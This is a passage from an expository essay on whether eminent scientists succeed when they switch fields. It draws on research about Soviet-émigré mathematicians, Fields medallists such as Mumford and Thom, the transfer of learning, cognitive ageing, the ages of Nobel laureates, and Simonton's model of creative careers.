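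These long gaps may have come before the decision to move. A mathematician who could no longer compete with the newcomers might publish nothing for three years, give up on the subject and then try another. Borjas and Doran say their study can't distinguish this from time spent retraining. They also suggest that moving became slower after 1992 because many people were leaving the same few fields at once.

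First moves became much more common about five years after the influx began, close to the average gap before a first American-style paper. By 2005, about half of the papers by people who began in Soviet-style fields were American-style, compared with 30 to 35 percent before the Soviet collapse. A study that stopped three years after the influx would have missed most of this movement.

The most productive mathematicians were least likely to leave. On one measure, the influx had less effect on the chance of a first move for mathematicians who had published more, and no effect for those who had published about 3.5 papers a year, a rate that only 1 percent reached. The effect was also 3.5 percentage points smaller for those who probably had tenure. On a second measure, which counted every paper outside the original group, tenure made no clear difference and earlier output mattered much less.

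Productive mathematicians who did leave seem to have lost less time. The figures below, calculated from Borjas and Doran's estimates, are for people without tenure who left Soviet-style fields. They show only how much the influx added to the usual delay after a first move.

| Papers per year before 1992 | Added delay (years) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 (90th percentile) | 0.8 |
| 2.1 (95th percentile) | Close to 0 |

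Changing topic was easier for the best mathematicians, so Borjas and Doran conclude that these mathematicians probably stayed because they gained the most from the new Soviet ideas. This fits with Teodoridis and colleagues' finding that specialists did well in fields where those ideas sped up progress.

The smaller delay is some evidence that able people learn new subjects faster, as those who think ability carries over would predict. But productive mathematicians usually have several projects under way, so they may have more work from their old topic left to publish while they learn the new one.

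Medallists published about as much when young as the Americans who stayed in their fields, but they changed fields more often. The two groups faced different incentives. The influx of Soviet mathematicians made some fields more competitive but also gave the best people there more to work with. A medal does not change the field, but it gives its winner the security to risk a few unproductive years. A highly able mathematician's willingness to change fields therefore seems to depend heavily on what she would gain by staying.

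### Nobel laureates

Borjas and Doran caution that their results for medallists may not apply to other prizewinners, according to *Prizes and Productivity* (2014), a summary published by NBER, the economics research organisation that circulated their study. Mathematicians rarely need expensive equipment, whereas a prize in the physical sciences may bring research money that raises later output. Nobel laureates are also much older than medallists when they win; Kollár gives their average age as 59.

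In *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), Li, Yin and colleagues found that Nobel laureates were much more likely to take up new topics after the prize than a random baseline would predict. The impact of their papers also dipped temporarily then.

The prize makes such a dip hard to measure because it draws attention to a laureate's recent papers. Those papers collect extra citations, which makes the next few papers look worse by comparison. To avoid this, Li, Yin and colleagues excluded earlier papers whose citation scores included citations made after the prize. They compared papers from the fourth year before the prize with papers from each of the four years after it.

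The temporary dip may have occurred because laureates needed time to learn their new topics, or because they spent the first year or two travelling and giving lectures. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing laureates who changed topic with laureates who won at the same age and stayed with theirs. An earlier study by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that laureates published less after the prize, but Borjas and Doran consider its comparison group too weak because those scientists had been less productive than the laureates to begin with.

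### Mumford, Thom and the limits of citation counts

Kollár notes that Borjas and Doran did not read the medallists' papers or examine how well their moves turned out. He assumes that exceptional scientists would do first-rate work in either field, so he considers a move worthwhile for society if they bring something original and unexpected from their old field.

David Mumford, who won the Fields Medal in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, made one of the best-known switches. He turned to computer vision in the early 1980s, in his mid-forties. In 1985, the year he turned 48, he and Jayant Shah published a first version of a method for finding the boundaries of objects in an image. The full paper followed in 1989. His first major result in the new field therefore took him roughly two to six years, depending on which version we count.

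Mumford and Shah treated the problem as a search for the simplest drawing that still resembles the image. A computer chooses a smoothed version of the image and a set of edges so as to make this total as small as possible:

cost = *a* × mismatch + roughness + *b* × length of edges

Mismatch is the squared difference in brightness between the smoothed version and the original, added up over the whole image. Roughness measures how sharply the smoothed version changes from place to place, excluding changes across an edge. The weights *a* and *b* control how faithful the drawing is and how readily it includes edges.

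Take a row of six pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, and let *a* be 1 and *b* be 300. Copying the row without an edge gives no mismatch but a roughness of 40² = 1,600. Blurring the jump reduces the total to about 710. Copying the row with an edge between the third and fourth pixels gives a total of only 300, so the computer draws the edge. If the brightness rose only from 10 to 20, copying the row without an edge would give a total of 100, so the computer would not draw one.

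Mumford and Shah's method became a standard starting point for research on dividing images into regions. It owes little to algebraic geometry, Mumford's original field, so his success is better evidence for the value of general mathematical ability than for the value of techniques from his old field. But he had a collaborator, and others were already working on similar ideas. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman published a probabilistic model of images that also marked edges explicitly. Without Mumford and Shah, someone else might have reached a similar formula a few years later.

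It is also hard to know what algebraic geometry lost when Mumford left, because citation counts don't include the theorems he would have proved if he had stayed. He had not obviously run out of ideas, since he and Joe Harris had published an important result about the space of all algebraic curves in 1982.

René Thom's move into biology yielded less. He won the Fields Medal in 1958, at 34, and published his book on catastrophe theory in 1972, the year he turned 49. He hoped to explain how an embryo takes shape by showing that the sudden jumps the theory describes come in only a few basic kinds. The mathematics proved useful in physics, such as for describing the bright lines that form where curved surfaces focus light. It was much less useful in biology, because researchers could seldom work out from the kind of jump they expected what to measure or how large the effect would be.

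In 1977 the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler argued in *Nature* that many applications of catastrophe theory in biology and the social sciences rested on faulty reasoning or poor evidence. Much of their criticism concerned models by Thom's followers, especially Christopher Zeeman, but those models were a large part of what the theory had offered these fields. Both the criticism and the successful applications cite Thom's book, so both would raise his citation count.

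Borjas and Doran present Thom as a success. They name him, Mumford and Stephen Smale as medallists who made outstanding contributions to pure mathematics and then brought mathematics to a distant applied subject. Smale is a poor example of what people do after a prize, because he began his best-known work on chaos around 1960, when he was about 30, and didn't win his medal until 1966.

Three famous cases don't show how the typical medallist's move turned out. To find out, researchers could list every medallist who spent several years working outside their original area and ask specialists in each new field which of the resulting ideas they had used. They would also need to ask about people such as James Simons, a mathematician and contender for the medal who left academia to found a hedge fund, because a publication database can't be used to distinguish his new career from retirement.

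## Whether problem-solving skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects

David Mumford's work on images used little of the algebraic geometry that had made him famous, so something more general than his old techniques probably helped him. Three main things could carry over to a new field. *General intelligence* is the ability to reason and learn in almost any subject. *Research habits* are practices that scientists learn on the job and can use in many fields, such as changing one thing at a time in an experiment. *Specific methods* are techniques for solving a particular kind of problem, such as Ryle's use of an interferometer to measure a source on the Sun.

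A physicist who moves into biology keeps all three, but they may not be equally useful to her there.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists use the word *transfer* for applying something learned in one situation to another. In *near transfer*, the new problem closely resembles the old ones, as when a physicist uses her model of one magnetic material to study a similar one. In *far transfer*, the new problem looks very different, as when she adapts the same model to a network of nerve cells.

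Researchers have argued for a century about how often far transfer happens. Detterman (1993) thinks it is rare even among professors, whom he describes as people "attempting to make one significant transfer". Others think it happens everywhere if you know where to look, according to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that the dispute has made little progress because people compare very different studies. A task can be far from the original in some ways and near in others, so Barnett and Ceci classify studies along nine dimensions. The last column of the table below applies these dimensions to a physicist who takes up biology.

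| Dimension | What varies | The physicist in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle | She may bring a particular equation or a broad preference for simple models |
| Performance change | Whether people become faster, more accurate or different in approach | She may approach a problem in a new way without solving it faster |
| Memory demands | Whether people have to think of the skill themselves | Nobody tells her which part of physics is relevant |
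| Knowledge domain | The subject | Far |
| Physical context | The place | Far if she has to work in an unfamiliar laboratory |
| Temporal context | The time since learning | Long for what she learned as a student, short for methods she still uses |
| Functional context | The purpose | Near, because both jobs are research |
| Social context | Whether people work alone or together | Far if she used to work alone and joins a large group |
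| Modality | The form of the task, such as written or practical | Near for calculations, far for experiments |

Barnett and Ceci consider it a mistake to look for a single average effect of far transfer. They see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but say many of the most important conditions remain untested. Few experiments resemble the situation of a physicist who has practised her methods for decades, because most test students on something they learned shortly beforehand.

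### Recognising that a method applies

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether students could apply a solution from one subject to another. They asked the students how a doctor could treat a stomach tumour without operating. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

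Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that explode when a large group of soldiers crosses them. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they reach the fortress together.

The table combines results from four experiments. In the experiments that used a story, students studied it and wrote it down from memory before they saw the tumour problem. Some also memorised two irrelevant stories.

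| What students received | Share who found the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 0–8% |
| The fortress story, without a hint | 41% |
| The fortress story, including those who succeeded only after a hint | 76% |
| Three stories, without a hint | 20% |
| Three stories, with a hint | 92% |

The hint was only that a story might help. Students who received it remembered the fortress story no better than those who didn't, so poor memory can't explain the gap between 20 and 92 percent. Most students knew enough to solve the problem but didn't realise it. The 20 percent was three students out of 15, and it may be too high because two of the three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories.

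The groups were small, but later work supports the main result. In Pedone's (2001) summary of this study and a 1983 follow-up, about 10 percent of people solved the problem unaided, about 30 percent solved it after reading the story, and a hint added roughly another 50 percentage points. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint made a significant difference. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people are much less likely to use an analogy without prompting when the two problems come from different subjects and look unalike.

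A scientist who switches fields may have the right method but never use it because she doesn't see that it applies. Contests such as InnoCentive reduce this risk by showing a problem to thousands of people, only one of whom has to make the connection. A single newcomer has to make it herself or have a colleague point it out.

Evidence is mixed on whether working on a problem first helps people recognise a solution from another subject. When Gick and Holyoak let students struggle with the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the fortress story, only 35 percent then found the answer without a hint, so the early start brought no benefit. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used related clues they came across after leaving a problem unsolved. If this result holds outside the laboratory, a physicist who has spent months on a biological question might recognise the answer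 in a physics seminar.

An experienced scientist should also find it easier to recognise where her methods apply than these students did. They had read one story about a general, in what they thought was a memory test, whereas she has used her methods on many problems. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people who meet several versions of a problem may form an abstract idea of its structure. But she may also find it harder to pick out the right idea, because she has a career's worth of possibly relevant ones and the students had at most three stories to choose from.

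Analogies can also mislead. In another version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The problem ruled out surgery, but 80 percent of the students who read this version suggested some kind of operation on the patient, compared with 43 percent of the others. Even a good analogy can keep people from thinking of other solutions. In one experiment, 28 percent of students who read no story thought of protecting the healthy tissue directly, compared with only 2 percent of those who had read about the divided army. A scientist who brings a favourite method to a new field may overlook alternatives in the same way.

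### Judgement built on familiar patterns

Research on chess gives a reason to doubt that a senior scientist's judgement about problems will carry over to a new field. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but pick better ones to consider. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

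In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, using positions from real games and random arrangements of the same pieces. The table shows how many pieces each player put on the correct square after a single look.

| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
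| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random | Under 4 | Under 4 | Under 4 |

If the master had a better memory in general, he would have done better on the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that he remembered familiar groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. Someone who can hold only about five items in mind can still remember 20 pieces if each item is a group of four. They think the master's ability to spot good moves also depends on recognising patterns learned over years of practice.

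Later research makes the contrast less stark. Mind Hacks' *Expertise vs Randomness* (2007) reports that a 1996 review by Gobet and Simon found that strong chess players keep a small advantage even on random boards. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found the same. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, even a random board can contain a few small groups of pieces that an expert knows, so the advantage doesn't suggest that experts have better memories in general.

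If a mathematician recognises promising problems the way a chess master recognises positions, she will lose much of that ability when she moves into biology. She might still recognise parts of a problem, such as an equation she has seen before. But these experiments tested memory for chess pieces, and choosing a research problem may depend more on reasoning and less on recognition.

### Research habits

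Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, found that the expert scientists they tested had many skills that apply beyond their own subject. They suggest this may be because scientists by definition look for something new, whereas chess players can rely on recognition because similar positions keep coming up. Two earlier studies they describe had reached different conclusions about such skills.

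In 1983 Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop production after several poor years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other regions, chemists, and students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the students spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

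The chemists' scientific training gave them no visible advantage over the students. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had useful skills but lacked the knowledge to apply them. The students were also studying Soviet policy, so they may have known more about the subject. In that case, equal results could mean that scientific training made up for some of the knowledge the chemists lacked. The task was also more like running a government ministry than doing research, so being a good chemist may not have helped.

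Schraagen's 1993 study tested a smaller change of subject. He asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola compared with two other colas. Psychologists who had never worked on taste or the other senses planned their studies as systematically as specialists in the senses did, and more systematically than graduate students from other areas of psychology. But specialists rated the outsiders' designs much worse because, although logical, many would probably have failed for practical reasons.

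Schunn and Anderson looked for the same division in a task closer to ordinary research. People remember material better when they spread their study sessions out, and psychologists disagree about why. One theory is that each session links the material to slightly different surroundings or moods, so more of these links are likely to match the conditions of the test. The other is that people retain material longer when it comes back after long gaps, because they may need it again after another long gap. Participants had up to 40 minutes to test both theories by designing experiments on a computer, which gave simulated results.

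Schunn and Anderson's participants were four psychologists who studied memory, six who worked in social or developmental psychology, and 30 students, divided by their scores on a mathematics admissions test. The six social and developmental psychologists were established researchers in an unfamiliar area, averaging 13 years since their doctorates and 36 journal papers.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Students with higher maths scores | Students with lower maths scores |
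|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke basic rules for choosing conditions to compare (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Drew correct conclusions about single factors | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
| Ran an experiment in which nearly everyone would remember everything or nothing | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

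Memory researchers and psychologists from other areas did about equally well on the skills that Schunn and Anderson classed as general, and both groups did far better than the students. On skills specific to memory research, the other psychologists did no better than the students. These psychologists often left out a factor that memory researchers knew to be important, such as the type of memory test. All four memory researchers worked out that the theory about surroundings was wrong, but far fewer of the other psychologists did, despite their good general research skills.

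The habits seem to come mostly from training rather than intelligence, because students with higher mathematics scores did only slightly better on the general skills. However, the groups of psychologists were very small, and Schunn and Anderson marked differences as noteworthy even when they had up to a 20 percent probability of arising by chance. The groups did not differ reliably on the measures in the last two rows, single-factor conclusions and uninformative experiments.

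Moving from social psychology to memory research is a much smaller change than moving from physics to biology. Social psychologists and memory researchers go to different conferences and publish in different journals, but they share many statistical methods. Schunn and Anderson also chose a problem that needed no technical vocabulary and supplied the question, the theories and the list of factors, so the newcomers avoided much of what makes switching fields difficult.

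Scientific training may not improve reasoning outside research at all. Schunn and Anderson mention several studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which scientists showed no advantage in general reasoning. These findings are consistent with scientists learning how to run an investigation without becoming more logical about everything else.

### Training and ability

Bigand and Tillmann (2022) report that several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, cast doubt on the idea that practice in one demanding activity, such as chess, makes people better thinkers in general. A review by Sala and Gobet found no improvement in unrelated skills from working memory training (practice at keeping information in mind while using it), commercial brain training, chess or video games. An analysis that pooled the earlier meta-analyses also found no effect.

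Whether music training improves unrelated skills, known as far transfer, is more disputed. Bigand and Tillmann blame the conflicting results partly on small samples and on differences between training programmes, tests, participants and control groups. The control group matters because children who choose music lessons may already differ from children who don't, and any new activity might help for a while. Bigand and Tillmann think researchers still need to establish whether far transfer from music exists, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether the training causes it.

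Training studies measure whether practice raises ability, not whether people who are already able do well in new subjects, so they don't show that an outstanding physicist will be ordinary in biology. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who take up chess score 110 on a reasoning test before they learn the rules, compared with an average of 100, and still score 110 after ten years of play. A training study would correctly find that playing chess had not raised their scores, but they would still reason better than the average person if they took up economics.

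When people solve two similar problems, it can be hard to tell whether they reused the first solution or were simply better at both. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the tumour problem. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 41 percent later thought of dividing the rays, compared with 13 percent of the rest. Gick and Holyoak think that reuse played a part, because the 45 students as a whole thought of dividing the rays more often than students who had never seen the general's problem.

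Recruiters have reason to care whether a scientist who switches fields succeeds through general ability or through methods learned in the old field. If a mathematician succeeds in economics through ability she had before she studied mathematics, an equally able economist would be the better choice, because he already knows the subject. But if she succeeds through a method that economists don't have, perhaps no economist could do the same work.

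General ability helps people in new subjects. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and test scores predict to some extent how quickly people learn a new job. But these findings mostly come from comparing people who vary widely in ability. If a brilliant physicist moves into biology, the leading biologists there are also highly able, so her intelligence gives her much less of an advantage over them than over the general public. Her past success may also owe a lot to knowledge of physics that intelligence tests don't measure.

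### What a switcher still has to learn

Intelligence carries over more widely than research habits or specific methods, but it can't replace knowledge of the new field and rarely sets a switcher apart from the field's best insiders. Research habits carry over well to neighbouring subjects, but the evidence for more distant ones is limited. They also give a switcher little advantage over insiders who already have them. A specific method can give her a large advantage, but only on problems it suits, and she may need help finding them. Of the three views of how switchers fare, these experiments best fit the view that results depend on the match between newcomer and field.

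Even with a suitable method, a scientist who switches fields has to learn which factors usually affect the results, which designs fail in practice and which problems are worth attempting. A little practice may not be enough. Schunn and Anderson's social and developmental psychologists ran nearly five experiments each on average and saw the results every time, yet most did not reach the conclusion that all the memory researchers reached. But they worked for less than an hour, and a switcher has years. She can also ask specialists about some of what she doesn't know. A specialist in taste, for example, could have told the outsiders in Schraagen's study that their designs for a cola-tasting experiment wouldn't work.

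## How age affects learning a new field and making discoveries in it

Learning a new field can take years, and an older scientist has fewer years left and may learn more slowly. But age may affect learning and discovery differently. A 60-year-old might take longer than a student to master immunology and still do excellent work once she has.

### Fluid and crystallised ability

*Fluid ability* is the ability to reason about unfamiliar material, and *crystallised ability* is a person's store of knowledge and practised skill. A mathematician entering biology uses fluid ability to work through a kind of argument she has never seen, and crystallised ability to recognise, in a paper about bacteria, an equation she has used for thirty years.

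Fluid ability starts to fall much earlier. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (2025) compares age groups on a new edition of a widely used intelligence test, and *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* estimates how three other abilities change over a lifetime.

| Ability | Typical task | Age when the average peaks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | Matching symbols quickly | Early twenties or before | *Cognitive Aging Revisited* |
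| Executive function | Ignoring distractions | 22 | *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* |
| Episodic memory | Recalling a list of words | 28 | *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* |
| Working memory | Keeping numbers in mind while using them | 34 | *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* |
| Verbal comprehension | Explaining what words mean | 45–54 | *Cognitive Aging Revisited* |

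The average person's processing speed falls steadily between 25 and 70, but they understand words about as well at 70 as in middle age. Verbal comprehension drops sharply only around 80. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), who tested tens of thousands of people online, also found that processing speed peaked in the late teens and vocabulary in the sixties or later. They concluded that people are not at their best in all abilities at any single age.

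People also keep gaining knowledge as they age. Among Dutch speakers, age accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in vocabulary size and education for only 4 percent, according to *Predictors of literacy in adulthood*. But older speakers had decades to learn their extra words, whereas a scientist who switches fields has to learn the new field's vocabulary in a year or two.

The exact ages in the table are unreliable. For learning and memory, *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations* puts the peak before 20. Yet *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026), which combines data on 14,389 adults from three surveys, reports no clear decline in memory until after 50. The tests differ, and some are too easy to separate good performers from very good ones. Scores also changed very differently among people of the same age,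 so an average is a poor guide to any one scientist.

### Why studies disagree about when decline begins

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers collect their data. A *cross-sectional* study tests people of different ages at one time, and a *longitudinal* study tests the same people again as they get older. Suppose that in 2020 the average 30-year-old scores 110 on a test and the average 70-year-old scores 100. A cross-sectional study would suggest that people lose 10 points over those 40 years. But if the 70-year-olds averaged 102 when they were 30, they have lost only 2 points. The other 8 reflect differences between generations, such as better schooling. (These figures are invented.)

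The psychologist K. Warner Schaie used longitudinal data to dispute the idea of early decline. In his Seattle study, which began in 1956, most abilities held up on average until about 60. Timothy Salthouse argued that longitudinal studies understate decline because people do better on a test they have taken before. Healthier and more able people are also more likely to come back for a second test. Reasoning ability probably declines somewhat before 60, but less than comparisons of young and old people suggest.

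*Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) uses literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, about three and a half years apart. The study averages the changes at each age and joins them into a curve covering ages 16 to 65. Literacy peaked at 46 and then fell slightly. Numeracy peaked at 41 and fell more, but not below its level in the early twenties. In cross-sectional data from 25 countries, however, both scores began to fall at around 30.

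Hanushek and colleagues asked employed participants how often they used their skills, at work and at home, for things such as reading memos or calculating budgets. On average, people with above-median use showed no decline up to age 65, while people with below-median use began to decline in their mid-thirties. After 40, university-educated workers continued to improve only if they used the skill often.

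This is encouraging for scientists, who read and calculate constantly, but it doesn't show that use prevents decline, because people whose minds are holding up well may keep more demanding jobs. The result also depends on how Hanushek and colleagues adjusted for regression to the mean between the two tests. Without the adjustment, frequent users appeared to lose numeracy after 40. The adjustment is reasonable, but if it is too large, the benefits of use are smaller than they look. Nobody took the tests more than about four years apart, so the curve combines people of different generations.

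A scientist who switches fields still reads and reasons all day, so the switch shouldn't weaken these general skills. She may lose techniques that she stops using, such as particular methods of proof.

### Learning a new subject late in a career

The psychologists Margaret Beier and Phillip Ackerman (2005) tested how well 199 adults aged 19 to 68 learned about heart disease and photocopying technology, a task closer to learning a new subject than remembering lists or calculating budgets. The participants learned partly from a laboratory presentation and partly by studying at home. People who already knew more about a subject generally learned more about it. Older people learned less from the presentation, where they couldn't control the pace, but age made no clear difference to what people learned at home.

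Senior scientists usually learn at their own pace, so age should hurt them less than declines in processing speed suggest. Prior knowledge may matter more. A topologist's background will help with the mathematical parts of biology but very little with the rest, and a 30-year-old biologist will learn about new developments in biology more easily than the topologist will. However, Beier and Ackerman's participants had only a short time to learn facts and weren't asked to use them in research.

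Eminent scientists also differ from the adults in these studies because they start from a much higher level, have more education and use their abilities constantly. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* reports that test performance peaked at 17 among people who had finished only high school, at 22 among those with a bachelor's degree, and later still among those with higher degrees. But these peaks came close to the ages at which people usually graduate, so recent practice at studying could explain the later peaks just as well as slower ageing.

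A high starting level offers only partial protection. Suppose a mathematician scores 145 on a reasoning test at 25 and 130 at 60, when young adults average 100. She still reasons better than about 98 percent of young adults. But the best young researchers in her target field may score as high as she once did. (These scores are invented.)

### The age of Nobel prizewinning work

Laboratory tests can't measure the ability to make important discoveries, so researchers have studied the ages at which people made them. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) determined when 525 Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work.

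| Field | Average age, all years | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 |

Around 1900, about two-thirds of chemistry laureates had done their prizewinning work by 40, but by 2000 almost none had. Prizewinning work before 30 had also become extremely rare in all three fields.

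In his own study of laureates and great inventors, Jones found that they started research later over the twentieth century, with no matching improvement in their chances of making a major advance after middle age. He estimated that Americans in these groups became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and that the age at which they were most likely to produce a major advance rose from about 30 to nearly 40. The average age of discovery also rose partly because the population aged, so there were more older researchers. Of the great achievements in his data, 42 percent came from people in their thirties, 30 percent from people in their forties and 14 percent from people over 50.

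Jones attributes the later start to longer training, as the burden of knowledge would predict. He also found that people whose training was interrupted by the world wars had to make up the missing years afterwards, even though they were older. If the same is true of senior scientists who switch fields, their age won't shorten the time they need to learn the basics.

Jones and Weinberg found that theorists did their prizewinning work an average of 4.4 years earlier than experimenters, after adjusting for the age at which each finished their education. A likely reason is that theorists can deduce a great deal from a few principles, whereas experimenters depend more on accumulated knowledge. For each year later that laureates received their highest degree, they tended to do their prizewinning work about 0.3 years later.

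Young physicists did especially well during the development of quantum mechanics. The share of prizewinning work done by physicists aged 30 or under peaked at 31 percent in 1923. The share done by those aged 40 or under peaked at 78 percent in 1934 and had fallen to 19 percent by 2000. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little about classical electromagnetism. Two years later he produced one of the founding theories of quantum mechanics.

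Theoretical work was also unusually common among prizewinning physics at the time, but that explains only part of the pattern, because the ages of both theorists and experimenters fell and then rose again. Jones and Weinberg suggest that quantum mechanics made some older knowledge less useful, though they don't claim to have shown what caused the change. Leading physics papers relied more on recent work during this period, which fits their explanation.

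There is less to learn in a field in upheaval, which might attract a senior scientist, but this lowers the barrier for everyone, including people in their twenties. A 50-year-old newcomer, like Heisenberg, knows little of the old theory, but unlike him she has not been studying the new one since she was a student. The Nobel data don't show whether people like Heisenberg succeeded because they were young or because they were new to the field.

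The data may also make late discoveries look rarer than they are. Laureates waited an average of about 17 years between doing the work and receiving the prize, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*. The Nobel committees don't choose people who have already died, so someone who makes a great discovery at 70 may not live long enough to win.

Age is a poor guide to individual cases. In Jones and Weinberg's data, fixed differences between fields account for 2.5 percent of the variation in age at discovery, and changes over time within fields account for 12 percent. Most of the variation is between people working in the same field at the same time.

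### Where a scientist's best paper falls

Prizewinning work comes mostly in mid-career, but that may be because scientists publish most of their papers then. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) tested this on nearly 2,900 physicists with long careers. They put each physicist's papers in order of publication and found that the most cited one was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. According to Gulf Times' *are you too old to find success*, physicists are therefore more likely to publish a celebrated paper if they publish a lot of papers.

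Under this rule, each of a scientist's *N* papers has a 1/*N* chance of being her best. Suppose a physicist has written 60 papers by the age of 45 and will write another 40. The chance that her best is still to come is 40 in 100, or 40 percent. If she slows down and writes only 20 more, the chance falls to 20 in 80, or 25 percent, because she has fewer attempts left, even though she is as good at physics as before.

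Sinatra and colleagues also proposed a simple model of a paper's impact:

impact = *Q* × luck

*Q* is a personal factor that stays about the same throughout a scientist's career, while luck varies from paper to paper. A physicist with twice another's *Q* would get twice as many citations from an equally lucky paper. A stable *Q* may not show that outstanding ability carries over to a new field, because these physicists had published in physics journals for decades. Their *Q* may reflect knowledge of physics and a reputation among physicists as much as general ability, so a physicist with a high *Q* could have a much lower one in biology.

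The rule is also only approximate. Lu Liu and colleagues (2018) found that a scientist's most successful papers tend to come close together, although the run can begin at any point in a career. *Generational differences in international research collaboration* reviews other studies that found that citations per paper fall with age. In one of them, average citations per paper fell until about age 50, but scientists' output of highly cited papers kept rising until they retired.

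On balance, a scientist's age alone gives little reason to think she has already written her best paper. But switching fields could lower the odds that it is still to come. If the physicist with 60 papers moves to biology and retraining cuts her remaining output from 40 papers to 25, the chance falls from 40 percent to 29 percent. It may be lower still, because this calculation assumes that each biology paper is as likely to be her best as each physics paper, which the pivot penalty makes doubtful for the first few years.

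### Simonton's model of a career

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton models a creative career as the gradual use of a stock of ideas. Hambrick (1998) explains the model's assumptions in a summary of one of Simonton's papers.

1. A scientist begins with the potential to have *m* good ideas in her field.
2. Each year, she has a fixed share, *a*, of the good ideas that she hasn't yet had.
3. These ideas go into her notebooks. Each year, she finishes and publishes a fixed share, *b*, of the ideas waiting there.
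4. Her output after *t* years is therefore p(*t*) = *c*(e^(−*at*) − e^(−*bt*)), where *c* = *abm*/(*b* − *a*) and e is about 2.718.

Output starts at zero because her notebooks are empty. It rises as they fill up, and later falls because she has fewer ideas left to have. The peak comes when the slope of the curve is zero, which happens when *a*e^(−*at*) = *b*e^(−*bt*). Rearranging gives:

*t* = ln(*b*/*a*) / (*b* − *a*)

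With *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.05, her output peaks about 22 years into her career (ln(1.25)/0.01). If she starts at 25 with a potential of 300 ideas, she peaks at 47, when she publishes about 4.9 papers a year.

Simonton writes in *Does Creativity Decline with Age?* that people at 80 can expect to produce about half as much as they did at their peak. The formula gives the same figure for someone who started at 20. The rates differ between subjects. Mathematicians tend to peak early and decline fairly quickly, while historians peak later and may hardly decline at all.

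The model does not directly predict the quality of each paper, but Simonton assumes that the share of successful works stays about constant through a career, so a person's best work should usually come when she is producing most. This assumption agrees well with the finding by Sinatra and colleagues, and the evidence for it extends beyond physics. Simonton (2000) writes in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise* that the ratio of hits to attempts fluctuates randomly over the careers of creative people.

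### Whether the clock restarts

In Simonton's formula, *t* is career age. For a scientist who stays in one field, that is the time since she began research. For one who switches, *t* could be the time since she began research or since she entered the new field. Suppose she began research at 25 and switches at 45. The table shows her output at each age as a percentage of the highest level the formula allows.

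| Age | If the clock restarts at 45 | If the clock keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0% | 99% |
| 50 | 49% | 99% |
| 55 | 78% | 95% |
| 60 | 93% | 89% |
| 65 | 99% | 81% |
| 70 | 99% | 73% |

If her career clock restarts when she switches fields, the scientist would at first produce much less than a counterpart whose clock kept running. Her rate of output wouldn't catch up until she was about 59, and by 70 she would have produced 17 percent less in total. But she would be near her peak in her late sixties, when her counterpart was in clear decline. If her best work comes when she is producing most, it should come late in life, well after an employer who judged her at five years had made a decision.

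The best evidence that switching fields could restart a scientist's creative career comes from people who started late. Simonton reports that creative output depends more on career age than on years since birth, and that some late starters do their best work only in their sixties or seventies. In Simonton's (1991) theoretical curves, a later start likewise shifts the whole career later. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Creativity a Young Person's Game?* defines career age as the length of time someone has worked in their field, so by definition a switcher's career age would restart at zero.

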